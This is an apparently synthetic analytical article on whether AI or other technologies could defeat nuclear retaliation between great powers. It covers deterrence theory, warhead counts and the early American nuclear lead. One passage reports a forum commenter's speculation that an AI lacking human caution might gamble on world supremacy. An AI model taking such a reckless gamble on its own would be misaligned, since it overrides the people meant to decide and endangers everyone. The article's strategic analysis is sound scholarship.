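# Whether any emerging technology could be a decisive weapon between great powers, with nuclear deterrence as the precedent

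## Nuclear arsenals, nuclear retaliation and the claim in dispute

A decisive weapon is a weapon, or a combination of weapons, that lets its holder impose its will on a rival great power while suffering only losses it is willing to accept. Nuclear weapons are the strongest existing case, and their history is the main evidence on whether a decisive weapon is possible. Only the United States had them from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Nine states have them today. Several of those states could still destroy an attacker's cities after a nuclear attack, so even a country far ahead in wealth, soldiers and technology cannot safely invade them. Analysts disagree about whether new technology, especially artificial intelligence, could change this.

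### The two claims

Some analysts see no decisive weapon in prospect, because they expect nuclear retaliation to remain possible whatever else is invented. The political scientist James Fearon takes this view of AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. He argues that nuclear powers would find it extremely hard to stop each other from being able to destroy their cities, and that far better AI would do little to help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. Fearon largely agrees with Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that AI is unlikely to make a successful first strike possible but could still greatly affect deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and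 Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, took a similar position on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposing case in a 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in 2025 that superintelligence, if its creators could control it, might conceivably yield a superweapon and give its owner a strategic monopoly, meaning complete superiority, including the ability to escape a rival's nuclear retaliation. Pimpale (2026) makes a more concrete argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, forecasting that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed to attack a rival's whole arsenal.

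Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, but usage varies. OpenAI's charter, which Goldstein and Salib quote in Lawfare, defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fearon uses the term for everything from present-day models to superintelligence, because people have made claims of military revolution about all of them.

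Both camps accept that nuclear retaliation is the obstacle to a decisive weapon. Winter-Levy grants that if AI undermined retaliation, one state could gain unrivalled power to threaten and coerce others, and Lalwani adds that very fast AI progress could change their assessment. Pimpale, in the other camp, accepts that disarming a major nuclear power has so far been prohibitively expensive. The camps disagree about whether anyone could become able to defeat retaliation, and whether the victim would have time to respond.

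*New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) lists several candidates besides AI that might help an attacker strike first, including hypersonic weapons, constant overhead surveillance of mobile missiles, and detectors that would pick up particles from a submarine's reactor.

### Deterrence, second strikes and counterforce

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It works when a government thinks the harm from retaliation would outweigh what it could gain by attacking. The state making the threat must therefore be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which is called second-strike capability. A large arsenal does not guarantee this capability. For example, a state with a thousand warheads at two airfields would have less of it than a state with forty on a submarine that nobody can find.

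A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it left the enemy unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, it would be a disarming first strike, also called a splendid first strike. The attacker need not destroy every warhead, but it must be confident that the surviving warheads will do no more harm than its leaders are willing to bear.

One defence against such a strike is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. The danger is a false alarm, so Russia and the United States require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack before authorising a launch. China appears to be building the same arrangement, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the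 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They cite US Defense Department assessments that China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China still says that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

### How an arsenal survives an attack

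States protect their weapons by hardening, hiding or moving them. The larger powers do all three so that no single failure leaves them disarmed. The United States spreads its long-range weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, a combination called a triad.

**Silos.** A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Its location is known, so it relies on its hardness for protection. As Pimpale explains, destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Silo missiles also react faster than any other part of an arsenal, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt. Having many silos also helps, because an attacker must use at least one warhead on each.

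That arithmetic favors the attacker when each of the defender's missiles carries several warheads that can fly to separate targets (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). One or two attacking warheads can then destroy many of the defender's, which, as Chyba points out, tempts an enemy to shoot first. The United States has cut each of its 400 silo missiles to a single warhead. China has built three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda count 320 launchers there and elsewhere for the silo-based DF-31B missile. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the new fields. An attacker that didn't know which silos were empty would have to aim at all of them.

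Most analysts regard ballistic missile submarines as the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy because they are hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar and other electromagnetic signals barely penetrate seawater, so navies have to listen for submarines, but the low-frequency sounds that travel far arrive distorted and mixed with shipping noise. Designers also choose propellers, hull coatings and machinery that reduce noise. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines have such trouble detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

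Submarines depend almost entirely on hiding for protection, since an attacker who finds one can sink it, and only boats at sea can hide. Britain always keeps at least one of its four nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, with about 40 warheads aboard. An American boat can carry up to 200, according to Winter-Levy, but Kristensen and Korda's figures of 20 missiles per boat and four or five warheads per missile imply 80 to 100 in ordinary conditions.

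A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. Crews protect it by moving it and hiding it under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and in a crisis they scatter from their bases. Like a submarine, it is easy to destroy once an attacker knows its accurate, current position. Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not have put up with nuclear missiles being driven around near their cities.

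Bombers on the ground are the most exposed part of a nuclear arsenal. They survive if commanders disperse them, hide them or get them into the air in time. Russia began 2025 with about 67 long-range nuclear bombers at two main bases. Ukrainian drones damaged several that year, leaving about 60, and satellite images show that Russia dispersed significant numbers to three other airfields. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks show that a state can lose part of its nuclear force to cheap conventional weapons. They came nowhere near disarming Russia, because its missiles carry most of its warheads.

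### Warheads and where states keep them

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. In the table, "deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could still use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total | Main means of delivery |
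|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Silo and mobile missiles, 13 submarines, about 60 bombers |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 400 silo missiles, 14 submarines, 65 bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Silo and mobile missiles, 6 submarines, 20 bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | 4 submarines, about 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 4 submarines |
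| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, 3 submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

These are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty that obliged Russia and the United States to exchange data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and Britain and France have both stopped publishing the size of their stockpiles. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile was about 4,600 warheads, 200 above the SIPRI figure. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, gives the same totals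 as SIPRI for 2026, but the same researchers produce both counts, so the agreement is only partly reassuring.

Some states could fire fewer warheads at short notice than the stockpile column lists. Worldwide, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China stores the great majority of its 620 warheads separately from their launchers, and the figure of 34 deployed rests partly on private statements by US officials. China would therefore have far fewer weapons ready to fire after a surprise attack than after the same attack late in a crisis, when crews had already fitted the warheads. This is changing, however. China's submarines now patrol almost continuously, perhaps with nuclear weapons aboard, and its missile units practise launching before an enemy's missiles can reach them.

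States also divide their warheads differently among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. Of about 1,670 deployed long-range American warheads, some 970 are on submarines, 400 in silos and 300 at bomber bases. Russia has about 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. China has assigned 509 of its 620 warheads to land-based missiles. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore hurt Britain, France and the United States most, while one in tracking truck-mounted missiles would hurt Russia and China but not the other three.

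### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani sets out three ways a state could take away a rival's second-strike capability. First, it could destroy the weapons, which would require locating every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and airfield and hitting them all before the rival could launch on warning. Second, it could stop the order to fire by disabling the rival's nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and communications through which leaders make and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Third, it could intercept the missiles in flight, reliably enough that the rival's threat of retaliation was no longer credible.

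An attacker could combine these. In Chyba's example, if an American first strike missed a few Chinese intercontinental missiles, defences that could stop only a few might be enough. A missile defence that would be hopeless against a full Russian attack can therefore still worry a government with a smaller arsenal. Pimpale breaks the attacker's task into six requirements, five of which are technical and fit within Lalwani's scheme. The sixth is that leaders would have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Even a perfect strike with Cold War warheads would probably have killed tens of millions of people through fallout.

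Fearon counts only a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as ways to avoid nuclear retaliation. He thinks disabling a rival's command and control would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored its communications.

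## What would make a weapon decisive between great powers

Writers on AI and war use several terms for an overwhelming advantage, and only some of those terms require the holder to escape nuclear retaliation. Evidence that AI could produce a lesser advantage can therefore be mistaken for evidence that it could produce a decisive weapon.

### Competing definitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. This is a very demanding standard because it requires overcoming every rival at once, including nuclear powers. Whether a technology meets it also depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA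 Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction. A state that could kill everyone on Earth, including its own citizens, would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

The phrase has since taken on other meanings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses it to describe a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the leading AI power will become able to neutralise its adversaries quickly while losing little or nothing itself. The paper cites Aschenbrenner, who expected the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses the phrase more narrowly, for the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Pimpale's definition is easier to check than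 Bostrom's, but a state could meet it and still be unable to govern anyone else.

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumption makes racing dangerous. They think superintelligence could provide this advantage only if military capability increased very suddenly, because rivals could match gradual gains with projects of their own, or interfere with the leading project once they saw where it was heading. Superintelligence would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

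The loosest of these terms is "decisive wonder weapon". Mitre (2025) used it in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which drew on a RAND paper written with Joel Predd. The example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that its first cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to retaliate with its own. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", a term adapted from nuclear strategy, though the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. Mitre says only that such an advantage could disrupt the military balance in key theatres, a much weaker claim than that it would let a state impose its will on a great power.

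Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish a strategic monopoly from subnuclear dominance, in which a state is far superior in everything except the ability to escape nuclear retaliation. Mitre's cyber weapon would, by itself, move its owner toward subnuclear dominance but not beyond it. Such a state might still get much of what it wanted from a rival, though not by invading it.

A weapon can be decisive without meeting Bostrom's definition, because its holder has to prevail over only one great power, not the whole world, and can accept some losses. It still has to do much more than Mitre's example would.

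### A test with five conditions

A weapon, or a combination of weapons, is decisive against a rival great power if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Retaliation: it prevents nuclear retaliation, or reduces it to a level that the user's leaders will accept.
2. Numbers: the user can build and deploy enough of it to deal with the rival's whole force.
3. Durability: it stays effective until the user has got what it wants, despite the rival's efforts to copy or counter it.
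4. Confidence: leaders trust it enough to stake their country on it, although nobody can test it in full.
5. Purpose: using it, or threatening to, achieves a political aim at a cost the user will bear, including any harm that the weapon itself does to the user.

The conditions on retaliation and durability come from Katzke and Futerman's two requirements. The other conditions come largely from objections by Fearon (in the collection by Kreps and colleagues) and by the political scientist Alex Weisiger.

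Governments differ in how much retaliation they would tolerate. Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still not think the victory worth the destruction of one major American city. Pimpale expects the definition of success to depend heavily on the attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two", and thinks that authoritarian governments and states already at war may accept greater losses. The same weapon could therefore be decisive for one government and useless to another. In peacetime, the number of arriving warheads that any government would accept is probably close to zero.

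A working prototype does not meet the condition on numbers. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design still depends on factories, production processes and thousands of decisions about how soldiers will use it. The people making those decisions have conflicting preferences and information they do not share, and a cleverer designer cannot solve that problem. The number of weapons needed may also be huge. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive a first strike.

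How long a weapon's advantage must last depends on how its owner means to use it. A surprise attack needs the advantage for only a few hours, and secrecy gives the victim little chance to prepare, but the attacker has to fight a nuclear war. An open build-up might persuade the rival to give in without a fight, but the rival has to know about the weapon to be coerced by it, and will then know what to counter. The advantage therefore has to survive whatever the rival does in response.

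Pimpale, who sets out these two approaches, thinks a state with better AI could improve its weapons faster than the defender could adapt, achieving a breakout two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Most sceptics expect the defender to keep up. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides responded to the growing importance of drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because Russia and Ukraine have had years to adapt to each other, and in the most worrying scenarios the defender has much less time.

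The condition on confidence may be the hardest to meet. A disarming strike would happen once, against a particular enemy, with no realistic rehearsal. Fearon contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day. He counts thousands of uncertain steps in such a strike and doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. For example, a plan with 1,000 steps that must all work, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time. Planners can add backups so that single failures matter less, but they still have to know how reliable each part is, and some parts will face the enemy's countermeasures for the first time during the strike.

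Expert assurances that a weapon will work are a poor substitute for trials. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, recalls that in 1966 the US Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a system for shooting down Soviet missiles. The army opened a single site for a later version in 1975, but it closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it could cope with a large attack. Leaders might be just as suspicious of an AI's assurance. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani doubted that a president who was told an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were would simply believe it.

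Leaders do sometimes gamble, however. Germany attacked France in 1940 even though, as Weisiger notes, its army could have been encircled. In *Superintelligence 7*, a LessWrong thread for readers of Bostrom (KatjaGrace, 2014), one commenter argued that the United States would have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world supremacy and a 50% chance of destruction, whereas an AI without human caution might take it. A frightened government might take it too, because doing nothing no longer looks safe to leaders who believe the enemy is about to strike. They may then accept a weapon they would never have trusted in peacetime.

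The condition on purpose is there because military success does not always produce the desired political result. Weisiger observes that the United States could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq, though it did not lack military strength in either. He thinks that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not help a country win its everyday disputes. This is a good objection to the idea that a decisive weapon would bring world domination, but a weaker one to more modest claims. A state that had disarmed its rival might only want it to abandon an ally or shut down a weapons programme, and neither requires an occupation. But a government with modest aims also has less reason to run the risk of a nuclear attack.

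### Destructive, new or useful in battle

Advocates of a weapon often cite one of three other qualities as a sign that it would be decisive. One is destructive power. Thermonuclear weapons vastly increased the damage a state could do, but Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that they were revolutionary because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Once both sides can do that, an even bigger bomb adds little.

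A weapon's novelty is weak evidence that it will be decisive. Officials and contractors predicted that rail guns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives, would revolutionise naval warfare. The US Navy cancelled its programme in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years, partly because the barrels wore out too quickly. A former Secretary of the Air Force had suggested that the airborne laser, designed to shoot down missiles just after launch from a modified Boeing 747, might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, objected that a working fleet would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes both cases, but also warns that people tend to underestimate what a technology will do in the long run.

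A weapon can also win battles without being decisive between great powers. Precision-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better surveillance helped an American-led coalition expel Iraq's army from Kuwait in 1991 after a ground war of 100 hours. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Neither defeated side had nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory even from a nuclear power, if the defender cared too little about the territory to take nuclear risks over it.

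### One technology or a combination

Weapons that are not decisive alone could be decisive together, because one may cover another's weakness. Finding a flaw in each candidate, a common way to argue that nothing in prospect is decisive, is therefore not enough to prove it. Examples of such flaws are that underwater sensors leave the silos intact and that missile defences let too many warheads through.

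Suppose a country has 600 warheads ready to launch. An attack that destroys 95% of them leaves 30. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view as being that such an attack would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. A shield that stops 90% of warheads would let 60 of the 600 through, so it is no use alone either. But if the attacker has both, about three warheads get through. That would still be a catastrophe, but it is close to the losses Pimpale thinks some governments might accept.

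Combining weapons helps when each limits the damage from the other's failures, as with the shield and the strike, but the separate attacks on submarines, mobile launchers and silos must all succeed. If each has a 90% chance of complete success and they fail independently, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%. They must also be ready at the same time, so Pimpale imagines a country pursuing several enormous projects at once. A rival that countered any one of them might spoil the whole plan.

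In the thread that KatjaGrace opened, one reader offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men with better technology had twice overthrown an empire. Others replied that the Spanish had also relied on imported diseases, on taking leaders hostage and on large numbers of local allies. If they are right, Spanish weapons were decisive only in combination with these other factors.

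Claims that AI could be decisive are nearly always claims about a combination of capabilities, because AI would affect a war mainly by helping people design, build and operate other weapons. Amadori and colleagues collect the capabilities that believers in the dominance doctrine cite, which include missile defences, drone swarms, cyberattacks and automated factories. Showing that one of these would fail against a nuclear power does not refute the doctrine, but its supporters have to show that enough of them would work at the same time.

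### Four imagined weapons

A bomb that could destroy an entire country, but not its submarines at sea, would not be decisive, because the submarines could retaliate. Even Britain's single submarine on patrol could devastate the attacker's cities. The bomb would not be much use as a threat either, because the rival would know that using it would ruin the attacker's own country. The same bomb might be decisive against a country that kept all its weapons in known places on land, provided it arrived too fast for that country to launch on warning.

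If a rival fired 600 warheads, a little under China's whole stockpile, a shield that stops 99% of them would let through six on average. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all 600 is about one in 400. Raising that chance to 95% would require a probability of about 99.991% of stopping each warhead. The prospect of losing six cities would deter almost any government, so the shield would not be decisive alone. The rival could also double its arsenal, which would double the number getting through, or bypass the shield. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the rival's warheads, only 30 would be left for the shield to stop. The chance of at least one getting through would then fall to about 26%,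 and whether a leader would accept that risk would depend partly on the leader.

A lethal pathogen that also spread to its user's population would not serve its user's purpose, whatever it did to the enemy. Fearon lists the difficulty of keeping one's own people healthy among the reasons states may hold back from using biological weapons. A government could try to vaccinate its citizens first, but a campaign covering hundreds of millions of people would be hard to hide, and the rival might copy the vaccine or prepare for war. Fearon allows that AI might help make pathogens more selective. Even a perfectly selective one would leave the victim's nuclear weapons in working order, and submarine crews already on patrol, who can stay submerged for months, would not catch the disease. The attacker's best hope would be that the victim never learned whom to blame. But an attacker that stayed anonymous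 could not make demands, so it could weaken its rival but not impose its will.

The last example is a sensor that reveals every submarine in the world for one day. It might be decisive against Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, if the attacker had weapons within reach of the boat on patrol and Britain's allies stayed out. It would not be decisive against Russia, because sinking all 13 Russian submarines would still leave nearly 1,100 deployed warheads on land-based missiles and at bomber bases.

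An attacker could be more confident in the sensor than one might expect, because navies know roughly how many submarines their rivals have and could compare that number with the number of contacts. Decoys could still mislead them. The sensor's main weakness is durability, since it works for only one day. A country that stumbled on the ability would probably waste that day, though one that could choose it in advance might have everything in position. Pimpale expects satellites to reveal submarines only temporarily and underwater drones to track them continuously. If drones could reach the submarines on the day the sensor worked and then follow them, one day of visibility might still be enough to keep track of the fleet.

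## The American nuclear lead from 1945 to the 1960s

After the Second World War, the United States came closer than any other country has to holding a decisive weapon against another great power. Japan, itself a great power, had surrendered within days of two atomic bombings. For more than a decade after the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in August 1949, the United States still had so many more nuclear weapons that some officials thought a disarming first strike might succeed.

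### Japan in August 1945

An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours, and on 9 August a second American bomb destroyed Nagasaki. Three members of Japan's six-man war council would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his throne, and the other three wanted further concessions. Emperor Hirohito sided with the first group that night and announced the surrender on 15 August.

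Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet invasion did more to make Japan surrender. Sadao Asada argued in a 1998 article that the bomb did. Hirohito told the foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war had to end, and the bomb let the army blame defeat on enemy science instead of its own failure. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) gives more weight to the Soviet Union. Japan's leaders had hoped that Stalin would mediate a milder peace, and the council did not meet to debate surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the invasion of Manchuria. Hirohito's statements support both views. Of the two causes, his broadcast to the public mentioned only the "cruel" new bomb, and his message to the armed forces two days later only the Soviet Union.

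Others think Japan was already beaten. American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports, and firebombing had burned more than sixty of its cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. That is a guess about what Japan's leaders would have done, and the Survey had an interest in showing what conventional bombing could achieve.

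The two shocks came too close together to separate their effects with confidence. But on any of these accounts, Japan had already lost its navy and its trade when the bombs fell, so the bombs were at most decisive in combination with other weapons. Japan also could not retaliate against American cities. In the same month, the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, which was already in Berlin.

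### A monopoly with few bombs

The US government kept the size of its early nuclear stockpile secret for decades. The Department of Energy published the official figures in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics, gives higher numbers, but the official count is more reliable.

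| Year | Weapons, official count | Total megatons | Weapons, Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The whole American nuclear arsenal of 1947 had less explosive power than one of the larger warheads on an American submarine today. Truman did not learn how small the arsenal was until April of that year.

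Using the bombs would also have been slow. *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, reports that the air force kept none assembled in these years. Putting one together took 39 men more than two days. Crews then had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over the top and hoist the bomb aboard. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one, all in a single group in New Mexico, and they could not reach most Soviet targets without bases overseas.

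The crews also knew little about their targets. Planners relied on wartime maps and captured German photographs for much of the Soviet Union. After General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, he ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949. The crews used old photographs like those they would have had of Soviet cities. LeMay later recalled that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. The monopoly therefore did not meet the condition on numbers for most of the time it lasted, and nobody who knew the force well could have had much confidence in it.

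### The Harmon Committee

By 1949 the United States had enough bombs to plan a serious atomic offensive. Its war plan called for attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked six officers led by the air force general Hubert Harmon what the attacks would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) concluded in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender.

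The committee estimated that the offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war with Germany and still won. The committee thought that, for most of the population, atomic bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda and strengthen the will to fight. The Soviet army would still be able to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. It would weaken later as fuel ran short, but how soon depended on stockpiles that American intelligence knew little about.

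These results were a best case, because the committee was told to assume that every bomb reached its target. A separate study was to examine whether the bombers could get through. The agreed conclusion is more credible because the committee had two officers from each service while the services were competing for money, and the air force had good reason to want a more favourable answer. The Joint Chiefs' draft reply accepted most of the committee's findings, but described the predictions about morale as informed opinion and argued that the oil industry would suffer far more than the average.

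Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of doing rapid, serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and wanted the forces ready to use as many bombs as possible early in a war. They thought it would help the United States win a long war that its armies and navies would still have to fight, so by their account it was far from a decisive weapon.

### What the monopoly obtained

The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with, but at the first big conference after the war, in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important. Communists took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria over the next few years, and seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The United States never threatened an atomic attack to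 stop any of this, so these cases show that owning the bomb did not by itself frighten Stalin into retreating, but not whether such a threat would have.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, which American, British and French troops held deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied West Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

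The bomb may have helped the United States during the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but did not shoot them down, and fear of an atomic war is one plausible reason. Truman was cautious too, and rejected a proposal to send an armed convoy to the city by road, partly because the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. The monopoly protected the United States from nuclear retaliation, but the threat to its allies was enough on its own to make war unattractive.

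### The case for preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He thought that once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, the choice would be between submission and a far more destructive war. He expected the threat to be enough, but in a 1948 letter he judged that the war would be worth fighting even though Soviet armies might first overrun and ruin Western Europe. He later denied having held this view, then acknowledged it in a 1959 BBC interview.

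The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, also favoured an early attack, arguing that waiting would only let the enemy arm. Some officials agreed. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly called for Americans to become "aggressors for peace". General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's few atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

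Truman's government disowned Matthews, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The moral objection was sincere, but officials also doubted that preventive war would work. NSC-68, the classified strategy review that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, repeated the Harmon Committee's central point that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Kremlin give in, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia.

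Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, had far more bombs than Truman but still rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1954 he asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had won and now faced a starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications. He asked what the civilised world would do with it. A decisive weapon has to achieve a victory worth having, and a larger stockpile made that harder because each additional bomb used would destroy more of what could be won.

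Eisenhower's policy ruled out preventive war but not pre-emption, meaning an attack on an enemy who seems about to strike. Air force planners relied on this distinction. In 1958, one colonel told an official war-study group that rejecting preventive war did not oblige the United States to absorb a surprise attack before launching its bombers.

### The Soviet test and the larger lead of the 1950s

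The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and American aircraft soon picked up the radioactive debris. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The American monopoly therefore lasted about four years, about half as long as the agency had thought most likely.

The Soviet Union did not match the American nuclear stockpile in numbers until the 1970s, although an article in Time introducing the AI strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describes the Soviets as reaching parity after about four years. By the end of 1949, the Soviet Union had tested one bomb and the United States had 170. The American lead in weapons grew for most of the 1950s. The Department of Energy lists 2,422 American weapons in 1955 and 22,229 in 1961. The stockpile's explosive power rose even faster once hydrogen bombs arrived, from 4 megatons in 1949 to 2,880 in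 1955.

The Soviet Union could attack the United States only with difficulty. In 1954, American analysts assumed that Soviet bombers could reach the country only on one-way missions. Pimpale thinks the United States briefly had nuclear primacy that decade, meaning it could have carried out a disarming first strike. The claim is plausible, but it depends on how many American deaths count as unacceptable.

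The government's own estimates of those deaths were very high. The secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee gamed a nuclear war for the president almost every year. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects many of its conclusions. In the 1958 study, 50 million Americans died and the Soviet Union practically ceased to be a world power, so the subcommittee judged that the balance of strength favoured the United States. In the 1959 study, 60 million Americans died within a year. Because these wars began with a Soviet attack, they are poor evidence of how an American first strike would have gone, but they do show that an enormous lead did not protect the country if its enemy moved first.

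### The Berlin crisis of 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to accept a new settlement for Germany that threatened their position in West Berlin. American plans called for progressively larger ground operations to keep the routes to the city open. If those failed, the next step was general nuclear war, and the United States had only one plan for it. At full strength, the plan would have sent 3,423 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. It was expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population in the first three days.

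Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought the plan was an absurd response to losing a battle on the road to Berlin. It also offered little chance of surprise, because the Soviet Union would almost certainly detect thousands of approaching aircraft and fire whatever weapons it had. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Kaysen proposed studying a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range nuclear forces instead.

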